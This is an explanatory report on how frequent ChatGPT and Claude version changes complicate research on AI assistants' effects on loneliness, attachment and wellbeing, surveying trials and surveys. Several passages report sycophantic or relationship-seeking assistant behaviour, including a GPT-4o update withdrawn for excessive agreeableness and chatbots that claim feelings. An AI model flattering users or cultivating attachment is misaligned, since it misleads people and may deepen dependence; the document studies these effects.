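# Measuring the Wellbeing Effects of AI Assistants That Change Faster Than the Effects Appear

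## How large is the gap between release cycles and wellbeing outcomes?

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for work and homework, and also for advice and company. This has led researchers to ask whether regular use makes people more or less lonely, shifts their mood, or leaves them dependent on the assistant. Such effects may take weeks or months to appear, and the assistants change faster than that. Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI changed the default model for free ChatGPT users at least fourteen times, about once every 32 days, and none of the resulting versions lasted much longer than nine weeks. Someone who fills in a questionnaire after three months of use has therefore used several different versions under the same name.

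### What a version consists of

The core of an assistant is a language model, which computes from the text so far how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and leaves fixed while the model is in service. The assistant also has system instructions, text that the developer puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set tone and rules. A router picks which of several models answers each message. Memory stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input, so two people using the same model can get different answers to the same question. Settings control things such as how much working-out a "reasoning" model does before it answers, which OpenAI calls thinking time.

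Here, a model version means one fixed set of weights plus the instructions and settings used with them. A change to any of these makes a new version, even if the name users see stays the same.

A release is the day a developer starts giving a version to users, often one group of subscribers at a time. Retirement is the last day anyone can use it. Both dates can differ between the app, where most people talk to the assistant, and the application programming interface (API), which outside software, including researchers' experiments, uses to call a model by name. Default tenure is how long app users get a version without choosing it. A snapshot is a dated model that the developer keeps available through the API under its own name. The outcome window is the time from when people start using the assistant to when researchers measure their wellbeing.

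User feedback is one reason versions change so often. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Developers also use feedback from the app less formally. OpenAI launched study mode, a tutoring feature, in July 2025 using only system instructions, and announced in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that it would train the behaviour into its main models after learning "what works best through iteration and user feedback". It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made the model's default personality warmer eight days later, after users had found it too reserved.

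Several wellbeing questionnaires cover the past two weeks, so they cannot measure wellbeing over only eight days. On the PHQ-9, a widely used depression scale, people rate how often nine symptoms, including low mood and poor sleep, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each rating runs from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7, for anxiety, and the WHO-5, for positive wellbeing, also cover the past two weeks. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often people feel, for example, left out, but specifies no period. These look-back periods are easy to confuse with the outcome window. A PHQ-9 score taken after twelve weeks of use describes only the last two weeks, although the first ten may have produced it.

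### The ChatGPT record from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The table follows OpenAI's everyday chat model, the one that answers when a user simply types a question. Most of the dates come from the OpenAI notes already cited, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and, for the autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.5's retirement, the change of 29 October 2026 and the planned retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI notices as copied by a tracker, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

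| Version | Default from | Plans | Documented changes while default | Left ChatGPT | Days as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro, Team; Enterprise and Edu later | 15 Aug: warmer tone. 3 Oct: handling of distress | 13 Feb 2026 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | Paid plans first, then Free | – | 11 Mar 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | Free and paid | 22 Jan: tone instructions. 10 Feb: response style | 12 Jun 2026 | 82 |
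| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | Free and paid | 16 Mar: fewer teaser phrases | Planned for Aug 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | Free and paid | 28 May: style. 24 Jun: advice and follow-up | 14 Oct 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Week of 6 Aug 2026 | Free, Go | – | Replaced in Chat from 8 Oct | about 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 Aug 2026 (on offer from 9 Jul) | Plus, Pro | – | Planned for 23 Dec 2026 | 62 |
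| GPT-6 Sol | 7 Oct 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | – | – | at most 49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 Oct 2026 | Free, Go | 29 Oct: shorter, less flattering | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | By 25 Nov 2026 | Successor to GPT-6 Sol | – | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Sol reached the API on 17 November. The Spanish news site Qué! reported it as ChatGPT's new default on 25 November (*OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, has no row in the table because it was a reasoning model offered alongside the everyday default.

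Six generations in the table have already been replaced as the default. Each was the default for between 29 and 97 days, with a median of about ten weeks. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Instant stayed the default for longer than a twelve-week study would take.

Until August 2026, free and paying users had the same everyday model, apart from a few days during rollouts. That month, OpenAI moved free users to Luna and gave Plus and Pro users a retuned Sol, a change it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). According to the Japanese edition, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the retuned Sol gives both the instant answers and the longer reasoning, and a billion people use ChatGPT each week. A survey that asks only "do you use ChatGPT?" now groups together people on different models. It also misses changes that reach only one group, such as the October update to reduce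 flattery, which went to free, Go and signed-out users but left the main model on Plus and Pro unchanged.

Retirement trails replacement by about three months. In June 2026 OpenAI stated that models will generally stay available in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor comes out, and the dates roughly bear this out. GPT-5 lasted 93 days after the release of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 lasted 90 days after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 lasted 101 days after GPT-5.3 Instant. The planned date for GPT-5.6 Sol, 23 December 2026, falls 92 days after GPT-6 Sol first appeared in OpenAI's Work and Codex products, but only 77 days after it reached ordinary chat. By then GPT-5.6 Sol will be two steps behind the default. (The plan has already drawn complaints from people who think the replacement inferior, as reported by Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.)

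These extra months help researchers less than they might. The older model is usually in a settings menu for paying users, so the people who stay on it are those who pay and look for it. Notice of a retirement can also be short. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Those fifteen days are barely longer than the two weeks that a single PHQ-9 covers. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also explains that old chats continue with the newer equivalents, so one long thread can contain replies from several models.

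### Counting versions in an outcome window

Suppose someone began using free ChatGPT on 15 January 2026, and a researcher measured the outcome at the end of twelve weeks, on 8 April. The default Instant model changed four times in between, on dates that OpenAI lists:

- For the first 7 days this person had GPT-5.2 Instant as OpenAI had shipped it in December.
- On 22 January OpenAI rewrote the system instructions to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. That version lasted 19 days.
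- On 10 February an update made answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and this version lasted 21 days.
- On 3 March GPT-5.3 Instant took over, with fewer caveats and dead ends. It lasted 13 days in its original form.
- On 16 March OpenAI cut back teaser phrases of the "You'll never believe…" kind. The remaining 24 days fell under this version.

That makes three versions within the first four weeks and five within twelve. No version accounts for more than 29% of the days. The closing PHQ-9 would cover 26 March to 8 April, when only the fifth version was in use. If the researcher had given it on 20 March instead, even its two-week look-back would have included a version change.

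OpenAI also changed the model in opposite directions, making it more conversational in January and more measured nineteen days later. If warmth affects loneliness, an average over the twelve weeks could hide two opposite effects. The March edit removed teaser phrases, which invite another message. Removing them plausibly affects how long people stay in a conversation, which studies of dependence measure.

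January to March 2026 was a busy stretch, so it would be unfair to generalise from it alone. A fairer count slides a window along the whole record one day at a time, from 7 August 2025 to 30 October 2026, for a free user with the everyday model. Each window contains the version in force on its first day plus one more for every change that follows:

| Outcome window | Fewest versions | Average | Most versions |
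|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 12 weeks | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 52 weeks | 11 | 12.0 | 13 |

As a rule of thumb, a study spans 1 + L/32 versions, where L is its length in days and 32 is the average number of days between documented changes. A four-week study can fall within one version, depending on its start date, but a twelve-week study of this group would have spanned more than one version from any start date in the record.

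Counting every change equally gives a tweak to phrasing the same weight as a new model. OpenAI describes most changes in a sentence or two and seldom gives their size, so nobody outside the company can weight them properly. Counting only changes of model name gives a lower bound of one to three models in twelve weeks and five to seven in a year. That mismatch is smaller, but still large for any study that runs a year. The number of changes that matter for wellbeing probably lies between the two counts, since some changes of tone may affect a lonely user more than a new model that is mainly better at spreadsheets.

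The calendar date is only a rough guide to which version a person had, because OpenAI often spreads a release over days. Signed-out users received GPT-5 Instant on 22 October 2025, eleven weeks after everyone else. OpenAI put GPT-4o back in paying users' menu on 12 August 2025, and a subscriber who preferred it could have stayed with it for six months while free users went through seven versions of the default. Two people who started on the same date can therefore have very different exposure histories, meaning which versions each person used, in what order, and how much.

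### Changes that carry no new name

The count above covers only changes to the everyday model's weights, tone and style. It leaves out changes to thinking time, memory and the models that take over when a user reaches a limit, as well as most changes to routing.

A change to an assistant can go undocumented for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users prefer faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened the Extended setting. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. It listed all of these changes in a single entry dated 4 February. For 25 days, Plus users who had picked Extended, the longest setting on their plan, got less thinking time than that setting was meant to provide. A researcher who followed the release notes day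 by day would have dated the change almost a month late. The number of documented changes is therefore a lower bound, because developers cannot list changes they have not noticed.

Routing matters most for the people wellbeing researchers are most interested in. During 2025 OpenAI's router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, judged that it now did as well as the reasoning model on such questions, and began routing these parts of conversations to it instead. Users in crisis on 2 October and a week later may have been routed to different models, while little had changed for someone asking about recipes. In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model, so their harder questions stayed with the Instant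 model unless they chose otherwise.

Heavy users have also used other models. For much of the period, OpenAI switched people who reached their limit on the main model to a smaller one that never appeared in the menu. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini became this fallback model on 9 April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced it on 6 July. This complicates research on dependence, which often compares heavy users with light ones, because the two groups differ in which models they used as well as in how much they used the assistant. The problem eased for free users in August 2026, when OpenAI lifted the limits on their text chats.

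Memory changes a user's experience of an assistant even when the model stays the same. In June 2026 OpenAI began updating stored memories automatically and doubled the memory capacity for Plus and Pro users, starting with those in the United States. Someone with a year of stored conversations and someone who signed up yesterday can be using the same version, by the definition used here, but have quite different experiences.

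At the other extreme, some versions were available for only a few days. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later because the model had become overly agreeable. In June 2025 it rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. A questionnaire that asks about the previous two weeks could not have isolated the effects of either version, although the first had the kind of fault that wellbeing researchers would want to detect.

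### Availability through the API

Models last much longer in the API. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in early 2026, both stayed callable there, and OpenAI promised advance notice before any future API retirement. GPT-5.5 likewise left the app in October without leaving the API. Anthropic publishes a full list of dates for its Claude models in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which makes it possible to work out how long a snapshot lasts:

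| Claude snapshot | Date in its name | API retirement | Approximate lifetime | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
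| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 (planned) | nearly 15 months | 60 days |

The two snapshots from early 2024 lasted about two years, and those from 2025 lasted between twelve and fifteen months. Anthropic now gives about 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the minimum it promises for public models. It commits to keeping its newest models available for at least a year, so Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027.

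A year is long enough for most studies that run on the API, but only just. A team that started using Claude Opus 4.1 on its release day and recruited for three months could have followed its last participants for nine months. The sixty days' notice before retirement is shorter than a twelve-week outcome window, so anyone who enrolled just before the announcement could not have finished on the same model. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. It has committed to preserving the weights, but studies cannot use them while outside researchers have no access.

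Researchers also have to check which model an API name refers to. OpenAI applied its updates to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 in the API as well as in ChatGPT, so the Instant model could have changed partway through an experiment that used the API. Only a dated snapshot guards against this, and even then the available settings may change. Anthropic's API version of October 2026 removed "temperature", a setting that controls the randomness of word choice and that many experimental protocols fix in advance.

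How long a study can run before the assistant changes depends on which version its participants use. A team that builds its own chat page on a snapshot can keep the same model until the snapshot is retired, at twelve months or more. Most large surveys follow people who use the ordinary app, where the default changed in some documented way about once a month. A snapshot is more stable, but it lacks the app's system instructions, router and stored memories. The results therefore describe the model's weights plus whatever the researchers added, and the ordinary app may affect people differently.

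## How long do wellbeing effects take to appear?

Frequent updates to AI assistants are a problem only for measuring effects that take longer to appear than the time between releases. Enjoyment and mood shift within a single conversation, loneliness has changed within two weeks, and attachment to an assistant shows within a few weeks. Broad measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing have hardly changed in experiments of up to four weeks, either because assistants have little or no effect on them or because the experiments ended too early.

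Most of the effects are small. Researchers usually state them in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much scores differ between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a shift of 0.2 SD to about the 58th. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

### Enjoyment and mood

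The most detailed time course comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model with openly available weights, so the researchers controlled the version. They adjusted its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot seek a relationship by joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five steering strengths, to conversations about either emotional matters or UK politics, and to a chatbot that either could or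 could not draw on earlier conversations.

Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. After the first one, they found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. A test that stopped after one conversation would have correctly identified the more engaging models but overstated their lead almost threefold. People also felt better after talking to the relationship-seeking models, by 2.5 points on average, but this advantage shrank during the month too.

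But early appeal does not always fade. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). Three groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with an AI that was sycophantic (it affirmed the user's views), neutral or challenging. A fourth group used no AI. People in the sycophantic group felt better understood by their AI from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. Their other ratings, including mood, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the four-week UK trial, by contrast, participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all conditions. The two experiments used different topics, models and wording, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

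Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and varied only the instructions and processing around it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the middle of that period, but the snapshot stayed available through the API.

One conversation can also change what people expect from the people close to them. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). Participants gave these answers minutes later, and the experiment did not follow them into actual conversations with the friend, partner or relative.

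### Attachment and reliance

Attachment takes longer to develop than enjoyment, but four weeks are enough to see it. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the warmer models than with the colder ones. Across all conditions it rose by 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer models.

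Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise looks like attachment building up with use, but the approaching end may have caused it instead. A twelve-week version of the trial could separate the two explanations. If distress builds with use, it should be as high in week four as it was in this trial, even with eight weeks of access left.

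The same doubt applies to the trial's figures on dependence. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who get a warmer model instead of a colder one. But they measured "wanting" as separation distress, so the final week contributes to it.

Other measures give better evidence of a gradual build-up. One is reliance on the AI, which here means wanting to bring it problems between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. They also felt more comfortable sharing personal information, and that gap grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points.

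Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The warmer models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of regular use, but had no significant effect after a single conversation. At the end of the study, 44% of the regular users chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, about twice the odds in the single-conversation group. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so differences between the groups could explain part of this contrast.

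Some attitudes form quickly and then persist. By the end of the first week, the warmer models had moved people towards seeing their AI as a friend more than a tool. In the US experiment, people with the sycophantic AI soon became more inclined to take personal problems to it. The gap in this inclination between the AI and close friends or family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) than in the neutral group, and it stayed smaller for all three weeks. Beliefs about AI consciousness seem to change only with repeated contact. A month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI can be conscious by about 5 points, while one conversation did not change it.

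### Loneliness and time with other people

One experiment suggests that loneliness can change within two weeks when people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for fourteen days in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group. People in that group also met more people in person and felt better supported. The gap in daily social contacts was still widening by about 0.014 SD a day, so two weeks may have been too short to show the full effect.

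The follow-up two weeks later is harder to interpret. By then participants were free to use AI again, yet the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD. It also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the block ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects need longer than two weeks to develop. The later effects may also come from four weeks of reduced use, because the fourteen-day group said it was still using AI less than the other group. (Usage records from those who shared them show a difference in the same direction, but it isn't significant.) The change from 0.10 to 0.16 doesn't show that the effect on loneliness grew, because the first figure averages over the two weeks, the second is from a single questionnaire, and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error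 on either.

At the end of the two weeks, 74% of the one-day group completed the survey, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. The results were similar after the researchers corrected for the difference in dropout.

ChatGPT changed while the study was running. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default the day before the first participants started, and OpenAI adjusted it during each of the study's two recruitment waves. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least a month beforehand, so they gave up a habit formed with earlier versions. Those who had held an account longest saw the largest fall in loneliness, while the time they usually spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. This could mean that the effects of AI build up over months or years, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

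Ibrahim and colleagues found that, among people who kept using AI, those with a sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world interactions over three weeks than those with a neutral one. Their average ratings were 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The group without AI answered only the first and last questionnaires, so the weekly measures have no AI-free comparison.

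*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of how different ways of talking to a chatbot affect people. The trial assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants used ChatGPT, but the abstract does not state which version or whether it changed. OpenAI, whose staff took part in the research, described mixed effects in its summary of the first analysis. For example, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use, but it still reports an association between choosing to use the chatbot more and having worse outcomes.

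Critics have objected that this association cannot show harm, because the trial did not assign anyone to longer or shorter use. People who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot more. The critics also point out that the effects were small, that participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and that the open-ended group was a poor baseline because its members could also talk about personal matters. They would have preferred an analysis of changes in loneliness, rather than of final scores adjusted for starting scores.

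The last of these objections is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two people both start with a loneliness score of 28 out of 32, and the heavier user finishes at 24 while the lighter user finishes at 26. An analysis that adjusts for starting scores would count this as two points in favour of heavier use, even though both people are still lonelier than most. The objection about cause and effect still holds, because a breakup in the second week could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat, and adjusting for their starting score would not correct for that. The revised abstract describes the heavier use as voluntary but does not address the critics' objections.

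### Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing

The experiments have found almost no effect on broad measures of mental health. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warmer and colder models was 0.00 SD for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

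Topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group improved by 0.09 SD and the emotional group stayed about the same, so the emotional conversations may not have been harmful. (The paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the improvement, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful.

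Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between their sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups after three weeks. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect of stopping AI use on emotional state or broader wellbeing, either during the two weeks or at the follow-up.

How soon an effect becomes visible depends on how much the two groups' experiences differ as well as on how quickly people change. Loneliness changed when people stopped using AI for two weeks, while a month with a warmer or colder chatbot left social health unchanged. The first study tested a much larger difference, comparing people using no AI with regular users, who used it for at least 15 minutes a day. In the second, a UK trial, everyone used a chatbot for five to ten minutes on weekdays, and only its manner differed between groups.

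### What a null result at four weeks rules out

A null result after four weeks is strong evidence against an effect that develops quickly, but only weak evidence against a slow one. Suppose that using a warmer model instead of a colder one would eventually lower emotional health by 0.20 SD, and that the effect builds up fast at first and then levels off. If half of it appears after *h* weeks, the effect after *t* weeks is 0.20 × (1 − 2^(−t/h)). The table works this out for four speeds:

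| Time until half the effect appears | Effect at 4 weeks | Effect at 12 weeks | Effect at 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.15 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 4 weeks | 0.10 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 10 weeks | 0.05 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.19 SD |
| 26 weeks | 0.02 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.15 SD |

The UK trial's confidence interval for emotional health excludes a decline of more than 0.05 SD at four weeks, which counts against the two faster speeds. An effect that takes ten weeks or more to reach half its size would still fit the data, even though after a year it would be as large as many effects in this field. A bigger trial of the same length would not help much, because a simple comparison needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 SD. Following the original participants for longer would be far cheaper, provided they could keep using the same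 version.

This calculation assumes that the effect starts on the first day, but some plausible harms would start later. If someone calls their friends a little less often, the friends may take months to stop calling back, and until then the person's answers to a loneliness questionnaire might not change. A four-week study would miss such a delayed effect, however many people took part.

A single questionnaire at twelve weeks could also be too late to detect an effect that appeared and faded within the first month, the way much of the warmer models' appeal did. Scales such as the PHQ-9 make this more likely because they cover only the previous two weeks.

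A null result is more informative when another condition in the same experiment changed the outcome. In a study of new college students described by 404 Media, texting with a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. Loneliness could evidently change within the study period, so the chatbot's null result is harder to attribute to the study being too short. The result is still weak evidence about what a year of chatbot use would do.

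### Following people for a year

Two research groups have followed chatbot users for about a year, without assigning anyone to use or avoid a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part in at least one of four surveys spaced four months apart, and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents reported using chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

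The influence seemed to run both ways. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and the reverse was also true. More social chatbot use predicted greater isolation when people answered a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection, which Folk and Dunn describe as more stable. A stable measure may take longer to change, or the single-question result may be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

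The four-month gap comes from the survey schedule, so it does not show that isolation takes four months to develop. An effect that appeared after ten days and lasted would look the same in these data as one that took four months. The surveys also asked about chatbots in general. At the pace of ChatGPT's changes since August 2025, a free user would use about five versions between surveys.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Most of the others had left the site through which the researchers recruited them. People who talked to the characters more intensively at the start were still doing so a year later, and those with more intensive use at the second survey reported lower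 wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association of −0.03 SD between early use and later wellbeing. The indirect association was −0.02 SD both for using the characters as companions and for sharing personal information. Early use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

These numbers are small, and the order of events is uncertain. The same questionnaire measured both later use and later wellbeing, so unhappier people may have turned to the characters more, as lonelier people did in the four-country survey. Time spent with other people accounts for much of the association in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but they measured it only at the second survey, so it is also uncertain whether it changed before or after wellbeing did.

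Half the participants had also been on Character.AI for more than a year when they took the first survey, and only 16% for less than three months. If the characters affect people mainly in the first few weeks, most of that effect came before the study began. Zhang and colleagues had no information about updates to the platform's models or rules, so they could not tell whether the product had changed between the two surveys.

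The studies divide quite sharply by length:

| Study | Comparison | People | Followed for | Version used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Randomised: sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Fixed snapshot of GPT-4o |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised: warmer or colder model | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B, steered by the researchers |
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised: text or voice, type of conversation | 981 | 4 weeks | ChatGPT, version not given in the abstract |
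| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised: 14 days or 1 day without AI | 625 | 5 weeks | ChatGPT and other services as they changed |
| Folk and Dunn | Observational, four surveys | 2,149 | 12 months | Any chatbot |
| Zhang and colleagues | Observational, two surveys | 1,182, then 439 | About 12 months | Character.AI, updates unknown |

None of these studies followed users of one fixed version for a year, and no other study seems to have done so. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research on AI companions as mostly one-off surveys, short experiments, and interviews or retrospective analyses. The longest experiment in which the researchers controlled the model lasted four weeks.

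Effects on attachment and loneliness can appear within a few weeks, which is less than the roughly ten weeks for which a typical ChatGPT model has been the default. Researchers who start promptly could measure these effects while the model is still in use, although OpenAI may adjust the model's tone partway through. Nobody knows whether the effect on general wellbeing is absent or slow. If it takes half a year to reach half its full size, a free ChatGPT user would go through six or seven versions in that time.

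## Does a change of version itself affect users?

A change of version may itself affect users. When a developer replaces an assistant, users get a different model and lose one they knew. Some react with grief or anger, which researchers have documented in online communities since 2023. Researchers know much less about how long these reactions last, or about the many users who never post about an update.

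The transition effect is the effect of the change itself, apart from the qualities of the old and new versions. It can distort a comparison made soon after the switch. Suppose a new version raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD compared with the old one, but the switch initially lowers it by 0.15 SD, and that loss halves every two weeks. Just after the switch, users would be 0.05 SD worse off and the new version would look harmful. After eight weeks, they would be 0.09 SD better off. Someone who joined after the switch would get the full 0.10 SD benefit from the start.

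People also use a new version differently at first. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become repetitive with GPT-3.5, but in their first few sessions with GPT-4 it varied about as much as a newcomer's. These people chose to switch, so they may have been unusually curious. Still, a before-and-after study of them would have compared settled use of GPT-3.5 with exploratory use of GPT-4.

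### Grief after updates

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

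The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Sadness and anger about loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts about this kind of loss and 15% of the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are percentages of posts about loss, so they can't be used to estimate how many users became unwell. De Freitas notes that the analysis covers language rather than clinical assessments, and that Reddit users probably use the chatbots more than most users do.

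The larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but the updates also differed in that Replika's users lost a whole feature and OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. A 30-day average cannot show whether a reaction faded. If 59% of ChatGPT posts had been negative for the first ten days and 20% for the next twenty, the average would still have been 33%.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues on the Replika change. Users felt that their companion's identity had changed, mourned it and had worse mental health, even though the app still worked. Banks collected responses from 58 users of another companion app, Soulmate, around the time it shut down. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A person's exposure history may therefore continue with a different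 company after a version disappears.

Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 to look for a pattern. They had suitable Reddit data for 19 of the events, totalling 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for news or seasonal changes that affected everyone.

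Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the disruptions. Do and colleagues list neither loneliness nor depression among the overall increases, but the immediate changes in both were larger when a disruption removed or restricted the features that sustained a relationship. Platforms could help users with the transition by letting them export their data or keep using the old version, and responses were worse on several measures when platforms gave little help of this kind.

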